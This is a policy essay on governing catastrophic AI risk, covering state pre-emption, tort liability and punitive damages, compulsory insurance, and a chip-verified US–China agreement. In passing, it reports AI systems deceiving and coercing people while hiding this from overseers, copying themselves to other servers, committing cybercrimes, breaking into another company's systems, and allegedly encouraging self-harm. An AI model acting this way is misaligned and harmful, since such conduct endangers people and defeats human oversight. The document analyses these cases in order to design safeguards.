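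The existing patchwork of state laws on frontier safety doesn't look very burdensome. California and New York both require a published framework, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day deadline. The argument against a patchwork is stronger as a warning about future laws. If one state required a safeguard that another prohibited, or each required its own auditor, developers would face real costs that did little for safety.

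The FRONTIER Act narrows pre-emption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so pre-emption would last until Congress changed the law.

The pre-emption clause is also unclear. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in these subjects, but doesn't explain what counts as new. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A state could argue that a law already in force isn't new, and a court would have to decide. If the states lost, their framework requirements would stop applying as soon as the bill took effect, up to a year before the federal duty to publish a framework began. Congress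 could avoid this gap by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin.

Trahan's reworked version would pre-empt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. The federal law would be a minimum, and California could keep experimenting with tougher rules. The industry would lose much of what it wanted from a national standard, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Supporters of a single standard would be trading state action for federal protection, and how good that trade is depends on whether the federal government enforces its own law.

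## The view that courts and insurers should make risk costly

Supporters of liability want to make developers pay for the harm they risk and let them find the cheapest precautions themselves, so that officials don't have to know which precautions work. In the three-lab example, the precaution would be worth $109bn to the labs and the public together. A lab that had to pay for all the harm it risked would take the precaution, even though it would cost $5bn and lose the lab another $5bn in business to its rivals. Full liability could therefore overcome the competitive pressure between labs as well as the externality, without a common rule on speed.

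Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants liability to be the main tool for governing AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he compares liability with a carbon tax. A government can tax carbon because it knows roughly how much each tonne adds to the risk from climate change. A tax on risky AI decisions would be hard to set because nobody can say how much a particular decision at a lab adds to the risk from AI. But people can often trace harm from AI to a particular company, which makes it easier to charge the company after the harm than before.

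Weil also argues that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules work best for spreading known precautions. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so the most useful precautions may not exist yet. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for them.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

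These arguments concern tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them. In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that this means identifying a reasonable precaution, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury. In theory, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents, but according to Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), courts in practice compare what the company did with the best practice in its industry. So a victim may well lose if all the labs neglect the same precaution.

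Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend the rule to frontier AI. A developer would then save money by taking any precaution that prevented more harm than it cost, whether or not other labs took it. Courts would also avoid hard technical questions about how much care was reasonable.

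Critics worry that strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage a project only if the risks exceeded the expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise work whose benefits go mostly to other people. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would also duplicate much of the injury insurance many people already have, which would raise total insurance costs. The people it was meant to protect would be worse off if the extra safety was worth less to them than the extra cost. This problem is greatest for ordinary injuries, which people usually insure against.

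Both negligence and strict liability normally lead to compensatory damages, which cover the victim's harm. American courts can add punitive damages, but they usually reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants courts to use them more widely.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no working courts or nobody left to sue. Even if a lawsuit is possible, the company may be what lawyers call "judgment-proof", meaning it doesn't own enough to compensate its victims. Noema points out that a company has no financial reason to avoid further harm once the damages would already bankrupt it. The lab in the three-lab example already loses its whole $300bn in the catastrophe, so the threat of a $10 trillion judgment wouldn't give it any more reason to be careful.

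Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2bn. The court divides that sum among the participants, so each receives an extra $20m.

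This award is the right size only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. Weil writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If the clinical trial had a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, a $2bn award would add $200m to the developer's expected costs. The award would have to be $20bn to meet Weil's aim.

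The numbers for a frontier developer could be much larger. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10bn, but the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1bn. Expected damages for warning accidents have to make up the other $9bn. If there is a 1% chance of a warning accident, the damages must be $900bn.

| Chance of a warning accident | Punitive damages needed | Can the $1tn firm pay? |
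|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90bn | Yes |
| 1% | $900bn | Barely |
| 0.5% | $1.8tn | No |
| 0.1% | $9tn | No |

The method fails here unless the chance of a warning accident is at least 0.9%, nine times the chance of the catastrophe. For a firm worth $100bn that takes the same risk, warning accidents would have to be 99 times as likely as the catastrophe. The method therefore works least well for small developers, whose models may be just as dangerous. Even the larger firm would have only $100bn left after paying $900bn, so it would have much less to lose in a later catastrophe.

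The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the damages would halve to $450bn. Weil accepts that such estimates are difficult, but says that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on one, at least implicitly. A jury also has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. Still, a jury that is wrong by a factor of two could overcharge or undercharge a company by hundreds of billions of dollars.

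Trout makes further objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Awards like these might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe might be hard to identify, and an award for one would give other developers only a vague idea of what to fix. American courts are also reluctant to make punitive damages a large multiple of the compensation. The punitive damages in the clinical trial are 200 times the compensation, and a $900bn award for an accident that did $10m of harm would be 90,000 times the harm. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow such multiples. Legislatures could also announce the rule before anyone is hurt, which matters because developers would be more careful if they expected to pay.

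Weil says his method won't work well if warning accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to prevent a catastrophe. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 are somewhat encouraging on the first point, since they exposed a danger without causing a catastrophe. But large damage awards could discourage companies from looking for such incidents. Anthropic might have hesitated to search its old transcripts if each discovery could have cost it billions. Weil's proposal would probably need to come with a duty to search for incidents and heavy penalties for hiding them.

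### How insurers can act as regulators

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates, because a company has less reason to prevent an accident if someone else will pay for it, a problem known as moral hazard. But the insurer then has a reason to prevent the accident. It can charge riskier clients more, require clients to pay part of each loss, inspect them, insist on certain precautions or refuse coverage.

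American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. Insurers can also share the cost of safety research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and insurers lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. In cyber insurance, two consortiums have started to pool some data on losses. Pooled data on AI incidents could reveal a problem that several labs had each seen only once.

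An insurer can also raise its premium as soon as it thinks a model has become more dangerous. This partly answers the objection that liability comes too late, because the developer starts paying before anyone is hurt. Weil (2026) adds in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an insurer, unlike an auditor chosen by the developer, risks its own money on its assessment.

However, an insurer saves money whenever a claim fails, whether or not anyone is safer. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients hide damaging information, and that insurers covering employment disputes focus on teaching employers to avoid lawsuits. He thinks strict liability would make this less common, because a company couldn't escape payment by hiding evidence of carelessness. But it could still hide evidence that its model was involved.

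### When insurance makes companies safer

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that did not fund his paper. He asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Something has to be making companies too careless in the first place, such as competition or overconfidence, and the insurer needs both the means to correct it and a reason to try. Trout expects the best results under these conditions:

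- **The harm is rare, very large and falls on outsiders.** Customers and courts already give companies reasons to prevent frequent accidents with their products. Studies of pollution insurance find that it sometimes increased routine pollution, but tended to reduce large accidents such as oil spills.
- **A few clients each have a large policy.** The insurer can then afford to study each one closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get much more attention.
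- **The insurer specialises in the industry.** Mutuals do especially well because the policyholders who own them share in any savings.
- **The insurer has little competition.** Otherwise it may pay for safety research and then lose the safer client to a cheaper rival.
- **The law is clear, stable and strict.** The insurer can then predict what it will have to pay, and has less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

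Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since there are few leading developers and they could cause large losses to outsiders. In one of Trout's examples, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before its developer shuts it down. Part of this happened a few months later in the Hugging Face incident.

The novelty of AI counts against this view. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well because they knew what kind of disaster to expect. But they failed to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. He adds that governments and markets didn't foresee these either, and suggests that a law could require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

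### Whether developers can pay

Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof. This surprised him, because he and Weil had both treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. But he tested the developers only against a liability of about $20bn, which he estimates is the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that much. Many start-ups plausibly couldn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay by raising more money, if the accident didn't scare investors away.

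The harm in the worked example is $10 trillion, 500 times the $20bn that a firm must be able to pay to pass Trout's test. The firm worth $1 trillion would pass, but it could cover only a tenth of the harm. Commercial insurance wouldn't help much. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, another $20bn of cover would raise the expected payment to victims by only $20m, while the expected shortfall is $9bn. Nor could insurers cover the $900bn in punitive damages, which is not far short of the $1.1 trillion surplus that Trout says backs all American property and casualty insurance.

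The chance of losses too large for commercial insurance may not be very small. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated that, under existing practices, 18 of the 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study counts financial losses as catastrophic from $100bn, which is five times Trout's limit. But deaths or damage to institutions could also make an outcome catastrophic, so these estimates aren't forecasts of insurance claims.

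The case for insurance therefore depends less on the money available to victims than on what insurers could make developers do beforehand. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for a major accident. From this intuition, he argues that competition and overconfidence matter more than a lack of money. If he is right, a somewhat higher premium probably wouldn't change their behaviour either, and insurers would have to rely on inspections and on making precautions a condition of cover.

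### Compulsory insurance and state backstops

An overconfident developer will buy too little insurance, so Weil and Trout would make it compulsory. Trout compares a weak requirement with a stronger one.

| | Weak requirement | Stronger requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Mostly small harms, with many exclusions | Named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure |
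| How much cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | An outside insurer with a high financial rating |

Trout expects that under the weak requirement, insurers would sell small policies and wait for data on losses, while the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The stronger requirement would force somebody to study catastrophic risks closely, but insurers might refuse to take part. The insurers Trout spoke to would charge around 6–10% of the amount covered for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars. He expects cover much above $500m to be unavailable. At 10%, $2bn of cover would cost $200m.

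His solution is for developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If they didn't, the government could make insurers cover the risk jointly, probably at higher premiums. Weil would go further and require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself couldn't deploy the model.

Insurers could then stop a model by refusing to cover it. Trout thinks that halting AI development because no insurance is available would be a "pyrrhic victory". Weil would accept a halt if a developer couldn't persuade an insurer or its own investors to bear the risk. Insurers may refuse because a model is too dangerous, or because they have no data on it. Weil's version is preferable if the first reason is more common.

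Someone must still bear losses above the insurance limit. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make the other frontier developers pay, in shares based on how risky each is. This would give them a financial reason to watch one another. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

The government could also take on the excess. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the cap, with the public bearing most of the remaining risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on this precedent to recommend limited and strict liability for frontier developers, backed by compulsory insurance, with only the developer liable. Weil objects that a cap would weaken AI developers' incentive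 to prevent the worst harms. He thinks a cap could make sense for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but that they don't know how to make AI safe.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge each developer for the excess risk, with premiums that depend on how risky the developer is. In the worked example, the firm could pay $9bn up front, without anyone waiting for a warning accident. This would work even for extinction, since the developer pays before the disaster. But officials would have to estimate the 0.1% in advance, so the scheme loses much of liability's original advantage, which is that no regulator needs to understand the risk. A flat levy would be simpler, but it would charge careful and careless developers the same.

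### Lawsuits and insurance in 2026

The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern harm to individuals. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Other suits allege that it encouraged a Connecticut man to kill his mother and that it enabled a mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 lawyers filed three more, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two for people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Eight states have also sued over harm to users, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

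Proving causation is difficult. OpenAI says that if anything can be called a cause of Raine's death, it was his own misuse of ChatGPT. In another case, James Gates alleges that the chatbot helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Even under strict liability, a plaintiff would still have to prove that the product caused the harm. Chat logs can help in cases like these, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no logs.

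Bowen Wan's case shows how plaintiffs can use a developer's own rules against it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents blame ChatGPT for a plan to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. OpenAI's published rules for its models let users override its guidance on medical advice but not its ban on reproducing copyrighted text. The family argues that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and says it has since discontinued the model involved. The allegations are unproven. If the argument succeeds, published safety frameworks could become useful evidence in court, though developers might respond by promising less in them.

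Congress is also under some pressure to act. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan in November 2026 calling for liability rules for AI, compulsory incident reports, and government power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

In late 2025 Trout found that more insurers were excluding AI from their policies as losses grew. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that this could make businesses less willing to use AI. But insurers are also creating new cover, such as the AI liability products from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB cited in *Acting with AI* (2026).

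Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worries about insurance are exaggerated. Many existing liability policies cover harm from AI without mentioning it, and they expect specialised AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which became a $16.6bn business in the United States alone. They may be right about everyday harms, but Trout notes that decades after the first cyber policies went on sale, most still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. AI insurance could grow just as large and still not cover the disasters that most concern supporters of compulsory insurance.

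## The view that only a US–China agreement, enforced through chips, will do

Supporters of an international agreement think national laws, lawsuits and company promises can achieve only so much, because no American law binds a lab in Hangzhou. As long as the United States and China each fear that the other will build superintelligence first, each has a reason not to slow its own developers. Supporters therefore want the two governments to slow down together and to check on each other by tracking AI chips.

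Suppose two of the labs in the three-lab example are American and one is Chinese, and an American law makes only the American labs take the $5bn precaution. Each American lab pays $5bn and gains $6bn from the lower shared risk, but also loses $5bn of business to the Chinese lab, so it ends up $4bn worse off. The Chinese lab gains $16bn without taking the precaution. If a treaty made all three labs take it, each would be $4bn better off.

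A national law could still be worth having, because in the same example the two precautions would save the public $200bn in expected losses, far more than the American labs would lose. But the law would let the Chinese lab pull ahead, and a government that sees AI as a source of military power may care more about that than about the money.

The American lead is also fairly short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop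 the development of superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe.

### Why chips

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a frontier model. People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds. Compute is physical, so governments can measure how much someone has and can withhold it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives these reasons for basing checks on compute, and adds that only a few companies have enough to train frontier models.

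The chips also pass through a narrow supply chain. Fabrication plants make them, usually to another company's design, using lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. Cloud providers and developers then install the chips by the thousand in data centres.

| Step | Main companies | Governments with power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips | The Netherlands, which licenses exports; the United States, which controls some of the technology inside the machines |
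| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan; Intel in the United States; SMIC in China | Taiwan, the United States and China over plants on their territory; the United States also through the American tools that foreign plants use |
| Chip design | Nvidia in the United States; Huawei in China | The designer's home government |
| Cloud and data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the United States; Alibaba in China | The country where the data centre stands; the United States also through conditions on exported American chips |

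The most concentrated of these steps is lithography, because ASML has no competitor in the most advanced machines. Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. In June 2025 the United Nations put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that all the important designers and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That description oversimplifies Taiwan's position. China claims the island and the United States arms it, so the most important factories are in a place the two countries might fight over. Inspectors would need the Taiwanese government's cooperation, and Beijing might refuse to accept that government as a party to any agreement.

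Control over the supply chain lets governments count chips as they leave the factory, record where they go and deny them to a rival, as the United States already does. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the best chip China may buy under licence is the H200, Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply, in which he thinks it is "probably many years behind". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that if the United States sells China no chips, the Chinese will "make them themselves".

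Denying chips to China also makes the chips it does have harder to count. China has little reason to show American inspectors its smuggled chips while American rules forbid it from having them. An agreement would probably need some kind of amnesty for those chips.

Governments can also ration compute or raise its price. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, mentions a rule requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Gan's racing labs put 55% into research, so this rule would cut their research compute by almost two thirds.

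None of these controls stops people from finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train this year would take about 120 in four years. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next frontier model.

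### Finding out what a chip is doing

Verification has to establish whether a declared data centre is doing the work its owner reports, whether it is also doing work its owner hasn't reported, and whether anyone has a large data centre they haven't declared.

*Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists ways to answer the first two. They include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices built into the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Traffic can help reveal training because chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that serve separate customers.

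Owners would also declare what their chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat some of that work at their own facility to check the results. If the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips could have done in a week, there was little computing time left for a secret project.

To find undeclared data centres, governments would compare chip sales with electricity use, gather intelligence, listen to whistleblowers and demand inspections of suspicious sites. This is harder, because no number of clean inspections can prove that there are no hidden sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this problem among the main challenges, along with the trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see trade secrets or military work. The paper still concludes that verification may be workable.

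Scher and colleagues think inspectors will need regular physical access at first. Remote checks are at an early stage, and a chip's owner could defeat some of them just by not installing an update. Better devices inside the chips could later allow fewer inspections.

Cost doesn't look like the main obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10bn, and the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. For a $10bn data centre, that is $10m to $100m.

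### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The Plan A that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 is not Greenblatt's Plan A of 2025, although he worked on both. Greenblatt's described a level of political will, while the 2026 plan is a particular deal. It assumes an unusually wise American president, while China and everyone else act in their own interests. Alexander describes the main steps:

1. **Control new chips.** The two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. Auditors from both countries check that they do.
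2. **Find existing chips.** Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records can help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of them.
3. **Move the chips to licensed data centres.** Each country can send auditors to the other's sites and install monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to get ready.
4. **Raise the ceiling together.** Companies train stronger models in the early 2030s, but both countries raise the limit on capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at models about as able as the best human experts.
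5. **Use those models to solve alignment**, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Until then, people rely on keeping the models inside secure data centres. Around 2040, once the problem is solved, the plan gives aligned AI the final say over a few things such as launching nuclear weapons.

The delay is limited to about a decade or two, for three reasons. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of the chips might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train such an AI on equipment too small to track.

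Kokotajlo adds that developers should publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing, but keep conversations with customers private. Everyone could then see the model architectures that Anthropic now withholds even from METR. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the appeal in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication would also let other companies catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he thinks a few companies with a large lead would have too much power.

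Kokotajlo also wants the parties to be able to reverse their progress if the deal fails. By then the world might have 10 or 100 times as much compute, so a new race would go even faster than the old one. Each country might hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres. Or the countries could build them abroad, for instance the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that the other side could destroy them without attacking its rival's territory. It sounds very hard to persuade governments to build abroad. According to KJZZ, Trump said in November 2026 that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres outside the country.

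A shared ceiling on capabilities applies equally to careful and careless companies. A government could also cap each company's assessed risk, the measure behind the 40% estimate that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Such a cap would reward companies for finding safer methods, but it would depend on the same kind of uncertain estimate as Weil's punitive damages.

The plan's authors put the chance that something like it will happen at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He still prefers the plan to the alternatives because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues.

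### Four scenarios and the MIRI draft

MIRI's researchers want to stop much sooner. In May 2025 two of them, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- **Light touch.** Companies develop AI with little interference, much as they do today.
- **A US national project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide.
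- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries slow down one another's projects by attacking them or threatening to.
- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later agree to use them.

Barnett and Scher think all but the last carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Under light-touch regulation, companies keep racing. A national project would still have to make superintelligence safe in a hurry, and might provoke a war with a rival that feared being left behind. Sabotage works only while countries can see how far their rivals have progressed, and it could escalate.

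Governments could build an off switch, meaning the capacity to halt AI development, without deciding to use it. Someone who thinks a halt would be premature could still want the off switch, because officials can't track down all the chips on the day they decide a halt is needed. This makes an off switch easier to agree on than a halt, and most of the work on verification would be useful for it.

The MIRI draft of November 2025 goes on to describe the halt. The United States and China would lead a council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would run the inspections. The rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

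| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The draft's limit on training is a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 begins to apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale.

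Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and they run at half that speed, 16 of them would do 10²² operations in about two weeks, 10²³ in five months and 10²⁴ in four years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore get around the approval rule without much trouble, but would take a long time to break the outright ban.

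The draft also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call this ban controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary because one good idea can undo years of limits on compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations. Inspectors would also check that the smaller training runs used only approved methods.

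Countries outside the agreement would face export controls, then sanctions, and finally unspecified measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work. Such threats may persuade a small country, but carrying them out against the United States or China would be very dangerous because both have nuclear weapons. The main penalty for either of them leaving the agreement would therefore be that the other starts racing again.

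The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, and broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Because governments won't accept all this at once, the draft proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the downsides of their draft agreement. The world would give up the benefits of stronger AI, and industry and financial markets would bear large costs. The United States would lose its technological lead, inspectors might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and data centres. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that openly broke the agreement might need little time to build a dangerous model. If countries dismantled their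 AI chips and factories instead, rebuilding them could take a decade or more.

The draft is also probably less sufficient now than when it was written. It concentrates on training and says that models capable of causing a catastrophe when used would need more invasive controls. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems. The parties to an agreement that permitted all existing models would have to decide what to do about models like those.

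### Cheating and better algorithms

A country that joined the agreement proposed in Plan A could secretly keep some chips. Plan A estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog replied that the project wouldn't need to win, because China could join the agreement to slow America down and keep a secret project as a bonus.

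This reply is right about the incentive to cheat, but inspectors would be slowing most of China's AI research as well, so a little cheating would hurt the United States somewhat without ruining the deal. Another comment on the blog more realistically describes a bargain in which the United States would give up some of its lead in exchange for years of alignment research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave.

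A country that hid 1.5% of its chips would have about 1/67 of its total compute for a covert project. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, they would make up that difference in less than four years. The estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade therefore seems to depend on slower algorithmic progress, which Plan A tries to bring about.

But publishing all research could have the opposite effect, because outsiders would see dangerous methods sooner and a hidden data centre could copy the most efficient ones. The MIRI draft avoids this by stopping the research, which requires policing what scientists work on. That policing gets harder as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project then needs fewer people who might reveal it.

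The choice depends on whether researchers are likely to find a way to build dangerous AI with little hardware. If they are, publishing every result is reckless and monitoring large data centres won't be enough. If progress continues to require a lot of compute, Plan A preserves more scientific freedom and lets more people look for mistakes.

### How much monitoring people would accept

Some readers of Plan A objected that it would let the American and Chinese governments see everyone's computing. One found this "as or more scary than the risks" of superintelligence. Alexander answers such critics in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He recalls a Washington insider complaining that people in Silicon Valley respond to ordinary regulatory proposals by claiming that only a world dictatorship could enforce them.

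Alexander has a good case for now. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres, so inspectors could leave home computers alone. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict exports. They also think an unregulated race is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

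The answer becomes weaker if algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to stop the same models. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary chip owners, restrict research or accept more risk. The MIRI draft would restrict research, which affects far fewer people than monitoring chip owners but affects them much more severely.

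### What China and the United States would give up

Alexander thinks China could accept Plan A because it shares some of America's fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would be better off with an enforced tie.

Getting Washington to agree would also be hard. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones American politicians are least likely to concede. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In November Bessent called the lead of American labs the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which supports Friedman's argument. To agree, an American government would have to fear losing control of AI more than it feared China catching up.

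Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely builds on it. If he is right, Scher and colleagues are too pessimistic in expecting a lone American pause to gain six months, because Chinese labs would slow down as they reached the frontier. If Chinese labs can advance by themselves, they would overtake the American ones. Either way, a domestic law could come before an agreement, and it would give American inspectors practice.

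### What smaller states could do

The two proposals differ on whether other countries must take part. Alexander says their participation in Plan A "isn't strictly necessary" but would offer them data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country, because otherwise the next competitor would catch up.

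Some smaller states have more influence than either description suggests. The Netherlands could refuse to export lithography machines, and Taiwan could require TSMC to report where its chips go. Countries with large data centres could admit inspectors before the United States and China agree on anything. These steps could make a later agreement easier to verify, though they could not make the two countries stop.

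### How far the talks have come

Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. The two countries did agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

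Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans to share testing methods and create a direct channel for serious incidents. The channel could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But a warning could go out only as quickly as the developer worked out what had happened, and in the Hugging Face incident the developer was slow to do so.

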